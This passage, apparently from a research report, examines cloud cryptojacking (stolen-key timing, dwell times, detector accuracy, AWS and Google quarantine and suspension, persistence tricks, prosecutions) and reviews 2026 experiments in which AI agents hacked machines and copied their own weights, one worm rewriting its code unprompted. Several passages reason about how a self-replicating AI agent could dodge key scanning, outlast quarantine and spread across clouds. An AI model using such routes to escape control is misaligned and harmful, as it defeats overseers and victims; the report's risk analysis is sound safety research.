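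Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an intruder who got into a victim's systems in late 2025 with AWS keys that had probably leaked about three years earlier, in a 2022 breach of a password-management company. TeamTNT was also slow to try Cado Security's decoy keys.

The time before a stolen credential is used therefore ranges from under a minute to several years. It is shortest for plain-text keys on GitHub, where many people are looking for them. A thief who bought or stole a large collection of keys may take much longer to try them all. An AI agent looking for computing power wouldn't need to get to new keys before the fastest thieves if enough old keys still worked.

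### How long intruders go unnoticed

Most published dwell times are far longer than the time it takes to start a miner. Mandiant's global median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The long-term trend is downward, from 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

The recent rise in median dwell time may have little to do with cryptojacking. Mandiant attributes it largely to espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share the year before, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. A change in the mix of cases can raise the median even if defenders notice each kind as quickly as before.

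Mandiant's figures come from investigations of what it calls targeted attacks. Cryptojackers usually take any open account, and the victim of a modest mining bill is unlikely to hire a firm like Mandiant. The true median for cryptojacking could be lower than 14 days, because mining uses a lot of computing power and costs the victim money, whereas a spy tries to leave no trace. It could also be higher, because many victims are small companies with nobody watching for intruders.

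### How victims find out

In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim found the first evidence of the intrusion. Outsiders told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%, usually to demand a ransom. Cryptojackers have no reason to announce themselves, so that last group is less relevant to them. In the other cases, victims found the intrusion themselves about 60% of the time and learned of it from outsiders about 40% of the time.

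According to longform.social, the median dwell time in the same report was nine days when the victim noticed first and 25 days when an outsider did. Outsiders catch the intrusions that victims have already missed, which have had longer to run, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean outsiders are slower to notice.

A cloud provider may notify a customer very early or very late. AWS restricted Unit 42's planted keys before the intruder had sent any requests, but only because the keys had appeared on a site that GitHub was scanning. When a key leaks somewhere that isn't scanned, the provider has to detect the theft from how the key is used. AWS's engineers identified the November campaign after they noticed similar techniques in several customers' accounts. A provider can see patterns across accounts that no single customer could, but the earliest victims may have to wait until enough others have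 been attacked for a pattern to appear.

Alerts from a customer's own monitoring are probably the fastest way to catch an intruder who has already logged in. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, flagged the November intruders for logging in from unusual networks and places, making requests that were unusual for the account, and contacting addresses linked to mining. But these alerts only help if the customer has switched the service on and somebody reads them and acts. GuardDuty's fullest checks also need an extra component that monitors activity inside the machines.

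AWS writes that it alerted customers "quickly" but gives no times. Qualys, which sells detection software, lists a failure to notice the unusual requests in real time as one cause of the same incident. Both accounts could be true if some victims had little monitoring.

A slowdown reveals a miner only if the miner shares a machine with something the victim uses, as in the test by Fuentes and colleagues. A thief who orders new machines through the control plane does not slow the victim's existing ones. Thieves can also cap a miner's processor use. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoGuard*, ran capped miners alongside ordinary web servers and databases. One miner's processor use looked much like that of the ordinary programs, and another's was lower.

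The bill shows charges that the other detection routes miss, but it may arrive late. If a customer checks only a monthly bill, mining that begins on a random day will run for about 15 days on average before the month ends. Automatic spending alerts can shorten the wait to hours, but only if someone has set them up and the theft is large enough to trigger them.

Thieves who mine more from one account are therefore easier to catch. A company with a large cloud bill might never notice the cost of a single miner, but the six-figure fees that Microsoft saw in some attacks would be hard to miss. A thief who spreads the same amount of mining over many accounts earns about as much and leaves each victim with a smaller charge to notice. Park and colleagues cite WatchDog, one of the older mining operations, which ran undetected for two years.

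### What the recorded times leave out

An intrusion that nobody discovers has no recorded dwell time. Suppose that thieves break into 100 accounts. The owners of 40 notice after a median of two days, and the other 60 never notice. A study of the known cases would report a median dwell time of two days, although most intrusions lasted until the thief chose to stop. Correcting that figure would require an estimate of how many cases are missing.

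*How leaky can it Git*, which covers 2020, reports that developers reacted to GitGuardian's alerts about leaked secrets in a median of 25 minutes. If half of all owners cancelled their keys that quickly, at most half of the keys would still work months later, but 77% of the secrets from 2025 did. Owners may have become more careless since 2020, but more likely the 25-minute median leaves out developers who never reacted, or counts steps short of cancelling the key. The newer figures are more informative because GitGuardian retested a fixed set of secrets, including those that nobody had dealt with.

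Annual reports have a similar problem with recent intrusions. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers investigations from 2025, so it can't include an intruder who got in that year and stays hidden until 2027. Old intrusions are also hard to date. Mandiant found that spies who used a program called BRICKSTORM to keep their access stayed for an average of 393 days. *M-Trends 2026* points out that many organizations delete their logs after 90 days and can no longer tell how such an intruder got in. If investigators can't find the real date of entry, the dwell time they record may be too short.

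Security companies also see only their own customers. Google Cloud's report gives two figures for the second half of 2025 that seem to conflict. In Google Cloud's own data, weak or missing credentials accounted for 27.2% of break-ins, down from 47.1% in the first half of the year. In incidents that Mandiant handled across the major cloud and software services, intruders exploited an identity problem in 83% of cases.

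Both figures can be right, because they cover different victims and "identity" is a much broader category than weak passwords. Google Cloud cautions that its data are a subset of what it observed and may not represent all customers. Data theft was a goal in 73% of Mandiant's cases, so they are a poor guide to mining. The drop to 27.2% doesn't prove that credential theft became rarer, because break-ins through software flaws rose sharply over the same period, which would have reduced the share of every other route.

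The studies also measure different intervals. Unit 42's five minutes runs from exposure to the first request, AWS's ten minutes from the first login to a working miner, and Mandiant's 14 days from entry to detection. Added together, the first two figures suggest about 15 minutes from exposure to mining for a key that a thief finds immediately, although they come from different campaigns. None of the three includes the time a victim needs to remove the miners, so none measures how long the miners survive.

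Even an accurate median can mislead if a few cases last far longer than the rest. Suppose nine victims find a miner after one day and a tenth finds it after 400. The median is one day, but the mean is about 41 days, and the tenth victim's machine did 98% of the mining. Mandiant's data have a similar long tail. BRICKSTORM's average is 393 days, while the overall median is 14. Long cases matter even more for an AI agent that can copy itself, because one copy that stays hidden can start others.

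### How well software detects miners

Researchers have trained many programs to detect cryptojacking, and some report scores close to 100%. In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) examined how such scores arise. They knew of no public dataset of cryptojacking recorded in real cloud systems, so they used two common substitutes. One contains traffic between internet-connected devices, and the other is a dataset of network attacks that researchers have used since 2009. Neither includes cloud bills or measurements from rented machines.

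The researchers trained six standard kinds of detector on this data. One was initially 99.996% accurate on the device traffic, but it relied mostly on the time of each event, because whoever made the dataset had recorded the attacks in blocks. A detector that had learned those times would be useless anywhere else. After the researchers removed the times and other identifying details, most of the detectors scored about 96%.

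Unfamiliar attacks caused a larger drop. The detectors were more than 99.5% accurate when the network test data contained only types of attack they had seen in training. On a standard test that included new types, they scored between 77% and 80% and missed some of the new types completely. Real intruders change their methods, so the lower scores are probably closer to what a company should expect.

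Even an accuracy of 96% can mean that most alerts are false. Let *p* be the share of events that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* the share of normal events it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are real is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the device data, 2.8% of events were attacks. Most of the detectors caught 96.6% of the attacks and raised false alarms on about 3.8% of normal events, so only 43% of their alerts were real. If one event in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alert in 40 would be real. Engineers who receive 39 false alarms for every real one may stop reading them, which would lengthen the dwell time even though the software had detected the miner. One detector raised only 17 false alarms among more than 100,000 normal events, but it missed over a quarter of the attacks.

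Park and colleagues used more realistic material. They ran 123 real mining programs on Linux, which most cloud machines run, and recorded the requests each program made to the operating system. Their detector, CryptoGuard, first looks for suspicious machines and then for the program responsible. It scored 96% and 92% on the two steps, on a measure that combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of miners caught. They also published their data, which partly fills the gap Chakravorty and Elsayed describe.

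These recordings show what a miner does once it is running. To test how soon a detector could spot someone using a stolen key, researchers would also need records of logins, orders for new machines and charges from compromised accounts. Cloud providers have such records, but without a public set of them, outsiders can't check AWS's statement that GuardDuty "proved highly effective" against the November campaign.

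## What do cloud providers do about the abuse, and why does it come back?

Large cloud providers can restrict a leaked key within minutes, but they usually leave the customer to find and delete any machines the attacker has already started. Suspending the account would stop those machines, but it would also stop the customer's own work, so providers tend to warn the customer first. Mining comes back when the attacker has kept another way in, when nobody fixes the original weakness, or when the attacker can open a new account.

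| Provider's step | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning public code for keys | Nothing by itself, though it sets off the next steps | Keys that leak where nobody is scanning |
| AWS's quarantine | New machines, new users and calls to hosted AI models by the user whose key leaked | Machines already running, and any other credentials the thief holds |
| Google Cloud's disabling of a key | New logins with that key | Machines already running, and temporary tokens that the thief already has |
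| A notice to the customer | Nothing until somebody acts on it | Everything |
| Suspension | All the machines in the customer's project | Stored disks, and the criminal's accounts elsewhere |

### Scanning for leaked keys

AWS searches public code and other public places for its customers' keys. Google Cloud runs a similar service with help from GitHub and GitLab, which have their own programs for spotting secrets, according to *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys* (Liu and Martucci, 2024). This cooperation let AWS restrict Unit 42's planted keys before the intruder's first request.

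Scanners can't detect keys that never appear in public, such as those that TeamTNT's worm sent straight to its makers' server. Shai-Hulud also posted its stolen credentials on GitHub, where scanners had a chance of finding them. An AI agent that bought keys from a criminal, or took them from a machine it had broken into, would avoid this defense without needing any special technique.

### Restricting a key without cancelling it

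When AWS finds an exposed key, it attaches a list of forbidden requests to the key's user. AWS calls this a quarantine. It created the first version of the list in August 2020 and last edited the third in March 2026. The current list covers about 100 kinds of request. A quarantined user can't start machines, create other users or keys, read or delete stored files, or call the AI models that AWS hosts.

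The list of actions blocked by AWS's quarantine policy has grown. Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, counted about 29 additions in October 2024 alone, but noted that the policy still restricted only a limited set of actions. Any request not on the list goes through if the key's own permissions allow it.

According to AWS, the quarantine policy does not affect existing resources. If a thief has already started twenty miners, they keep running, though the quarantine stops the thief from starting more. AWS chose this approach so that customers could keep managing their machines and their own software wouldn't break. Even so, a customer's program would stop working if it used the quarantined key to read stored files.

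A light copy of a self-copying agent that reached its AI model through the stolen AWS key would lose access to the model as soon as AWS quarantined the key, even though its machine kept running. A heavy copy with its own weights on a rented machine would keep running, but it couldn't use that key to rent a machine for the next copy.

### Disabling the key altogether

Google Cloud goes further with the keys of service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people. Since June 16, 2024, it has by default disabled any such key it finds exposed publicly. Liu and Martucci, who announced the change a month in advance, acknowledged that it might interrupt customers' working software. Customers may opt out, in which case Google notifies them of an exposed key but might not disable it until somebody abuses it.

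A thief can still have some access after a stolen key is disabled. A program that logs in with a key receives a temporary token, which it sends with each request. According to Google Cloud, a service account's token exists separately from the key and remains valid until it expires. That takes up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has chosen longer-lasting tokens. An hour is more than enough time for intruders who need ten minutes to start mining.

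The customer can close this gap by disabling the whole service account, but that immediately cuts off every legitimate program that uses it. Google Cloud also describes a less drastic option, which is to block the account's most sensitive permissions while investigating. Neither option deletes a miner that is already running.

### Notices and the division of duties

After a quarantine, AWS opens a support case, posts an alert on the customer's dashboard and emails the customer's security contact. The message identifies the exposed key and, where possible, where it appeared. Google Cloud writes to the project's owners and security contacts. These notices are useful only if they reach someone who will act on them, and Google Cloud asks customers to make sure its compliance emails don't go to spam.

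The customer then has to do most of the work. Google Cloud tells customers with leaked service account credentials to review recent activity, revoke the credentials, replace every other credential in the affected projects and delete any unauthorized machines. AWS similarly described the late-2025 mining campaign as falling on the customer's side of its shared responsibility model.

Google Cloud investigates reports of unauthorized charges but holds customers responsible for charges that result from poorly secured resources. A provider that collects such charges loses little when a thief uses an established customer's account. When a criminal opens an account under a false name and never pays, the provider bears the loss. Providers therefore have a stronger financial reason to stop fake customers than to stop thieves in real customers' accounts, though wanting to keep those customers gives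 them some reason to stop the thieves too.

When Google automatically disables keys, it takes on a little of the customer's responsibility. But the underlying problem remains, because many companies still rely on keys that work until somebody cancels them. According to PPC Land (2026), Google Cloud warned all its customers in March 2026 that these long-lived credentials remain a leading cause of unauthorized access.

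### Suspension

Suspension is the strongest step in the providers' public guidance. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* explain how Google suspends a project, the unit in which a customer groups machines, files and permissions. When Google detects a violation, the owner must fix it immediately, or Google may suspend the project. Suspension shuts down everything running in the project and locks the owner out, though the owner can appeal. After nine months Google marks a suspended project for deletion, which takes about another 30 days.

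Google can also suspend the billing account that pays for a project, for example over suspected fraud, which suspends all the resources attached to that account. If one criminal's projects share a billing account, this could stop several at once. But stolen accounts belong to different victims, so Google would have to find and suspend them separately.

The guidelines give no standard deadline for fixing a violation. Google gives customers a limited time, which each warning email specifies. A warned customer's miners may therefore run for hours or days after Google detects them. The response time, which is one of the two parts of survival time, is not public.

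Suspension also stops machines without immediately erasing them. A miner's files may stay on a suspended disk for months, as might an AI agent's weights. Google asks owners who appeal to explain what caused the problem and how they fixed it. If an owner gets the project back without having removed all the unwanted files, the miner or agent could start again.

### Why providers hesitate to shut customers down

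A provider that detects a miner still has to work out whether the customer is allowed to run it. Google, for example, bans mining on free trials but otherwise allows it with prior written approval. Suspending an established customer's account could also take a website, a payroll system or a hospital's records offline.

Suspending an account immediately, instead of sending a warning, is worthwhile only when *qA* > *B*, where *q* is the chance that the alert is right, *A* is the harm that immediate suspension would prevent if the abuse is real, and *B* is what the outage would cost the customer. *B* counts in full even when the alert is right, because the customer is a victim of the theft. If a miner would cost the customer another $5,000 before a warning took effect and the outage would cost $20,000, suspension would do more harm than good even if the provider were certain of the abuse.

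A fake account contains no legitimate work, so an outage harms an innocent customer only if the alert is wrong, and the provider can act on weaker evidence. A dangerous AI agent would also change the calculation, because *A* would include harm to people outside the account. But the provider would have to know it was dealing with an agent rather than a miner or an ordinary program.

Google's suspension of Railway, a company that runs other people's software for them, shows how large *B* can be. Railway spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud, according to The Stack. On May 19, 2026, an automated action by Google suspended Railway's main account along with many others. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) wrote in Railway's *Incident Report* that the suspension was a mistake and came without warning.

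After Google Cloud suspended its production account, Railway filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 UTC and regained access to the account seven minutes later, but its machines were still stopped and its disks were unreachable. The disks came back just before midnight and the network more than an hour and a half later. Railway put the outage at about eight hours. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reported that Railway's three million users couldn't retrieve their backups during the outage and that Google had given no public explanation. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reported that the suspension followed suspicious activity.

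The outage also affected programs that Railway ran on AWS and on its own hardware. These kept working at first, but the system that Railway's network used to locate each program depended on Google Cloud. When the network's saved copy of the locations expired, users could no longer reach the programs, which were still running. Suspending an AI agent's account in one cloud might similarly disrupt its copies in other clouds if they relied on that account for instructions, but it wouldn't turn them off. Railway has since begun to remove its dependence on any single provider, and a capable agent could do the same.

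Railway could call an account manager at Google, but smaller customers may wait much longer. Twelve days before the Railway outage, a Google Cloud community manager posted *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* (ErikaB, 2026), which noted an increase in complaints about suspensions, often over suspected misuse of keys or hijacked accounts. Appeals sometimes took up to three weeks. A small company that depends on one project might not survive that, so Google has good reason to be careful about suspending projects because of an automated alert.

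### Smaller providers, and warnings between companies

AWS's and Google's policies don't bind smaller companies that rent out GPUs unless those companies run on a larger cloud. Google Cloud tells customers whose main business is hosting others to publish rules on what they prohibit, accept reports of abuse and act on them promptly. A GPU company with its own data center has no larger provider to enforce such rules.

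There is some evidence about smaller hosting companies in general. Unit 42 found that one mining group preferred traditional hosting companies that had added cloud services. In a Ukrainian case, police say one person broke into more than 5,000 accounts at one hosting company. Neither example is strong evidence about GPU specialists. Their machines are scarcer and more expensive than ordinary ones, which might make theft easier to notice, but a small firm may have nobody on duty at night to respond.

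GitHub and GitLab automatically report the leaked keys they find to the cloud providers that issued them. Providers also share what they learn after attacks. AWS published signs that other companies could use to recognize the late-2025 campaign, and the intruders' container image is no longer available on Docker Hub, the public site that hosted it.

Neither AWS's nor Google Cloud's guidance on compromised accounts describes a way to warn rival providers about a fraudulent customer or an intruder who may target them next. Privacy and competition might make this difficult. Without such warnings, a criminal can use the same false identity at another provider. An AI agent spreading across clouds would benefit too, because each provider would see only the few copies on its own servers.

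### How intruders keep their access

Abuse can persist in several ways, and each calls for a different response. An intruder may create extra identities, such as a spare user or key, so that cancelling the original credential does little to keep them out. They may also make machines harder to delete, or spread them across services and regions so that the owner misses some. Or they may leave nothing behind but be able to return through the same opening because nobody has fixed it.

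AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* reports that the intruders created additional identities and made their machines harder to delete. They switched on termination protection for every machine they launched. This ordinary safety feature prevents customers from deleting an important machine by accident, so victims had to switch it off before they could delete the miners.

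This takes little effort for a person who knows about the feature. Automated cleanup has more trouble, because a script that expects every deletion to succeed may fail and leave the miners running. The trick delays the response without making the miners harder to detect. AWS now advises customers to write down in advance how they will deal with protected machines.

The intruders probably made the cleanup even harder by using groups of machines. A cloud customer sets a target size for such a group, and the control plane replaces machines that disappear, so an owner who deleted the mining machines but overlooked the group would soon have new ones. In this respect the group resembles a self-copying program, except that the provider's software does the copying.

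After starting the miners, the intruders created a new user with permission to send email, which AWS thinks they wanted for phishing. They also set up a small program that anyone on the internet could trigger without logging in. Either could have kept working after the stolen key was disabled. AWS's quarantine blocks creating users and keys for this reason, but it helps only if AWS applies it before the intruder has created them.

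Failing to close the original opening matters most with worms that enter through exposed services. If a company deletes a miner but leaves Docker open to the internet, the worm will find the machine on its next scan and infect it again. Worms such as Kinsing can survive this way for years without hiding especially well.

Stolen credentials create a similar problem, because they keep working until their owner cancels them. Adlam's *AI-Assisted Intrusion* describes a September 2026 case in which a person directed AI agents through a company's systems in under ten hours. The company's rules blocked a malicious change to the code that sets up its cloud systems, but the intruder had already taken cloud keys by another route, and blocking the change did not cancel them.

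### What eradication takes

Google Cloud publishes instructions for customers whose credentials have leaked. Put together with its advice on mining alerts, they amount to a long job:

1. Cut off the compromised identity, including any temporary tokens, and wait for the tokens to expire before restoring it.
2. Replace the leaked credential and every other credential the intruder could have reached.
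3. Delete all unauthorized machines.
4. Search the logs for everything the compromised identity did, including anything it did while acting as another identity.
5. Look for users and keys created during the incident, and remove them.
6. Repair the opening that let the intruder in.

A company that replaces its credentials before cleaning a programmer's compromised computer may have to replace them again. Google Cloud warns that an intruder who still controls the computer may copy the new credentials as soon as the programmer logs in again.

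The log search is often the hardest part. A missed identity leaves the intruder with a way back, and the customer can't be sure the search was complete, especially if the intrusion began before the oldest surviving log. Adlam also points out that different people may be responsible for a company's code, its build system and its cloud account. One of them can close a case while the intruder still has access through another's system, so Adlam recommends putting one person in charge of the whole response.

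AWS can apply its quarantine automatically because the list of forbidden requests is the same for every customer. But deciding which users, machines and programs belong in an account requires knowledge of the customer's business that the provider mostly lacks, so the abuse can return even when the provider responds quickly.

### PurpleUrchin and the free accounts

Some cryptojackers don't need to keep access to an account because they can get another. PurpleUrchin, a mining operation, opened free and trial accounts in bulk, a practice called freejacking. It is therefore a useful case for judging whether suspension works against someone who can replace an account almost immediately.

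*The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022), a report for Sysdig, describes an operation with more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on Buddy. All three companies gave programmers small amounts of free computing time to build and test software. The operation used each GitHub project for only a day or two. Some projects then disappeared, and Sysdig couldn't tell whether GitHub had removed them or the operator had discarded them after using up the free allowance.

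That allowance was 2,000 minutes a month, or about 33 hours. If GitHub suspended an account after two days, the miners might already have used the whole allowance, and the operator would then have lost almost nothing from the suspension.

Sysdig estimated that the operator would use about $103,000 worth of GitHub's resources to earn $137 from mining. At Sysdig's estimate that each free account costs GitHub $15 a month, that comes to nearly 7,000 accounts, each earning about two cents. This is profitable only if accounts cost almost nothing to open, so the operator had automated the whole process and got past the checks meant to block automated sign-ups.

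Sysdig had seen only a small part of the PurpleUrchin operation. About ten weeks later, Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* put the total at more than 130,000 accounts, of which 100,723 were on Heroku. Unit 42 traced the group's activity to August 2019. The group used false or possibly stolen card details for some accounts and left the bills unpaid, though one of the largest unpaid balances the researchers found was only $190.

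The group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute at its peak in November 2022. Sysdig had made the operation public the month before, so publicity evidently didn't stop it right away. Unit 42 cautions that it could see only some of the accounts, so the true numbers may be higher.

With a steady supply of new accounts, the average number in use equals the rate of opening multiplied by the average lifetime. At four accounts a minute, day and night, and a lifetime of a day and a half, about 8,600 accounts would be in use. To keep that number below 100, GitHub would have had to remove each account within 25 minutes of its opening. The peak rate may not have lasted whole days, but the calculation shows why suspending accounts one at a time could hardly keep up. Making accounts slower or more expensive to open reduces the number just as effectively, and proposals for identity checks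 on cloud customers aim to do this.

PurpleUrchin is a better precedent for copies of an AI agent that call a hosted model than for copies that run the model themselves. The free machines had two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a model whose weights fill 140 gigabytes. The small program that calls a hosted model would fit easily, though the company that hosts the model could still cut it off.

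### Two prosecutions

Arresting the person behind an operation should keep it from coming back more reliably than suspending accounts, but it takes years. In the American case, Charles Parks, who called himself CP3O, mined from January to August 2021. He took more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two well-known cloud providers and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*.

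Parks opened accounts under various names and companies, rather than stealing other customers' credentials, and left the bills unpaid. Both providers asked about unusual usage and the growing debts, but Parks deflected their questions, telling one that he was building an online training company for 10,000 students. *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), the office's earlier announcement, adds that he persuaded the providers to raise his level of service and let him pay later.

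The case also shows that suspending an account can achieve little against a person with other accounts. Parks had five accounts at one provider, according to Reddick in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*. Prosecutors alleged that the provider twice suspended an account for nonpayment and fraud, and that Parks was using a new one there within a day.

Police arrested Parks on April 13, 2024, more than three years after the fraud began and about two years and eight months after it ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. In August 2025, a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz.

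The Ukrainian case did involve other people's accounts. Police arrested a 29-year-old in Mykolaiv on January 9, 2024, on suspicion of mining more than $2 million in cryptocurrency (Europol, 2024). The activity began in 2021, according to The Record's *Ukrainian arrested for infecting US cloud provider with cryptomining malware*. Police said the suspect had hacked 1,500 accounts at a subsidiary of a large online retailer and used more than a million virtual machines, but did not say how many ran at once.

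An American cloud provider brought the case to Europol in January 2023. The three parties then worked together for a year to identify and locate the suspect. Europol presents this as a success, and it was fairly quick for such a case. But a provider can't wait a year to stop mining, so it has to rely on its own measures in the meantime.

In a later Ukrainian case, the arrest took longer. In June 2025, police arrested the 35-year-old accused of breaking into the hosting company's 5,000 accounts. According to Antoniuk's *Ukrainian police arrest hacker who used hosting firm's servers to mine cryptocurrency*, the suspect had carried out attacks since at least 2018, moved often to avoid the police, and cost the company an estimated $4.5 million.

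In all three cases, investigators could eventually find a person and the computers, bank cards or purchases that connected that person to the crime. If a person launched a self-copying AI agent, police could look for them the same way. Arresting that person would not stop copies that no longer needed instructions, and somebody would still have to find each account the copies were running in.

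## Can AI agents copy themselves to other machines today?

Some AI agents can copy themselves in laboratory tests. In experiments from 2026, agents broke into test machines, installed working language models there, and in some cases used the new copies to reach more machines. The researchers had told the agents to do this, made the machines easy to enter and supplied the hardware. None of the three main experiments tested whether an agent could get computing power by taking over cloud accounts.

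### Earlier tests of separate skills

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested the parts of replication one at a time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families in RepliBench, a set of tasks from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The scoring was generous because it allowed ten attempts at each task. A model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 0.52).

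Scores on separate tasks also don't reliably predict whether an agent can complete a whole run. An agent that gets each of eight steps right 90% of the time will complete all eight 43% of the time. Another team tested the whole copying process in 2025. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target machine. Experiments in 2026 have superseded these results.

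### From one rented machine to the next

Air and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Palisade Research, tested the break-in as well as the copying. Each agent started on one machine with a prompt to break into a second, find login details there and use them to install a complete copy of the model's weights, the software that runs the model and the agent's scaffolding. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered a request.

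| Model in charge | What it installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

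Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but it did not copy itself. Its weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls, so the researchers gave it the weights of an open-weight Qwen model to install. The next copy in the chain would therefore be a Qwen model, which has a success rate of 19%, compared with 81% for Opus. The Qwen models did make heavy copies of themselves.

The researchers' headline figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Refusals were erratic, with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refusing 62% of the time against one target, never against another, and 78% of the time in the third stage of the tests. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also train the refusals away, so the figures that exclude refusals are the better guide to what a criminal could do with an open-weight model.

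Breaking in was usually easier than the steps that followed. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the target in all 36 runs but moved the weights in only eight and produced two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, moved the weights in 35 of 36 runs. Qwen3.6-27B moved the weights whenever it reached that step, but it often failed to start the model afterwards. Air and colleagues attribute most late failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room in their context windows. Better scaffolding could probably fix both problems.

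The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes. In some runs, without anyone suggesting it, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, instead of copying them from the starting machine. An agent that can do this needs to carry only its small program from one victim to the next.

#### Copies that make copies

The researchers also tested whether a copy could copy itself. They saved each successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and started it against a new target. These copies succeeded in 9% of runs at the second stage and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. With one attempt at each stage, a chain of three would succeed about once in 1,000 tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001). An agent outside a test could retry after a failure, so the low success rate would slow replication more than stop it.

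In a separate trial, an AI agent copied itself from machine to machine without human help. The researchers rented four machines with GPUs from three companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. The agent broke into the next machine, installed itself there, passed on the prompt and started the new copy, which did the same. The chain made three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers ended the trial. They report only one such run, which shows that a chain is possible but is too little evidence to estimate how often one would succeed.

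Like the mining worm PCPcat, the agent moved between cloud providers by breaking into individual machines, so it didn't need its own account. The researchers had already opened the accounts for those machines and would pay the bills.

### A worm on a simulated company network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Toronto, gave an agent a whole network to explore. Their worm makes both heavy and light copies of itself. On a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a heavy copy, which includes its program and an open-weight language model. On any other machine, it installs a light copy, which has only the program and sends its queries to a model on one of the GPU machines. The worm can therefore spread to devices that can't run the model themselves.

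The test network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. Five represented machines with GPUs. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started the worm on one attacking machine and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. In some runs, the copies reached a seventh generation.

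Only 44% of individual attempts to take control succeeded. Most failures happened because the model chose a workable approach but made mistakes in the code. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from another copy. Some machines were much harder to take over than others, so three attempts on a machine would succeed less often on average than the 82% expected if attempts were independent. After a week, more than a third of the network still had no copy. The number of copies grew at a roughly steady pace at first, then more slowly as the easy targets ran out.

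Unlike the older cloud worms, Guan and colleagues' worm worked out its own way into each machine. It could also use information published after its model's training had ended. When the researchers added machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after that training, and let the worm look up the descriptions, it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Fixing one flaw would therefore not stop such a worm, though fixing flaws quickly would leave it fewer ways in.

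#### How much help the worm had

The figure of 20.4 counts copies of the worm's program, not copies of the language model. To run several tests at once on limited hardware, the researchers had every copy send its model queries to a shared pool of GPUs, even after the worm had captured a machine that represented one with a GPU. In separate tests on machines with real GPUs, installing the model worked in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues say the shared pool did not raise the overall success rate but may have made the worm spread faster.

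The researchers also wrote tools that packaged the worm's program, moved it and started it. The model kept making setup errors without these tools, but with them the worm copied itself onto 88% of the machines it controlled. The researchers did much of the routine work in advance and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. A criminal could write such tools too, but an agent acting alone would have to build or find them.

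The researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide or make itself harder to remove, so the experiment doesn't show how long such a worm would go unnoticed. They also withheld parts of the design from publication. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get past an obstacle, although nobody had instructed it to improve itself. Because of this, the team kept its containment controls on systems the worm couldn't reach and checked the worm's logs against direct inspections of the machines.

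### Small models on household devices

Servers with powerful GPUs are fairly scarce and their owners have reason to watch them, while cheap household devices are plentiful and often badly secured. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, tested how far an agent could get on devices like these. Anthropic published their research, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, on October 12.

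They tested different steps in different experiments, and it is easy to run the results together:

- **Running a model on cheap hardware.** The researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, so an answer of 500 tokens would take about 21 minutes.
- **Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware.** An agent using a model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.
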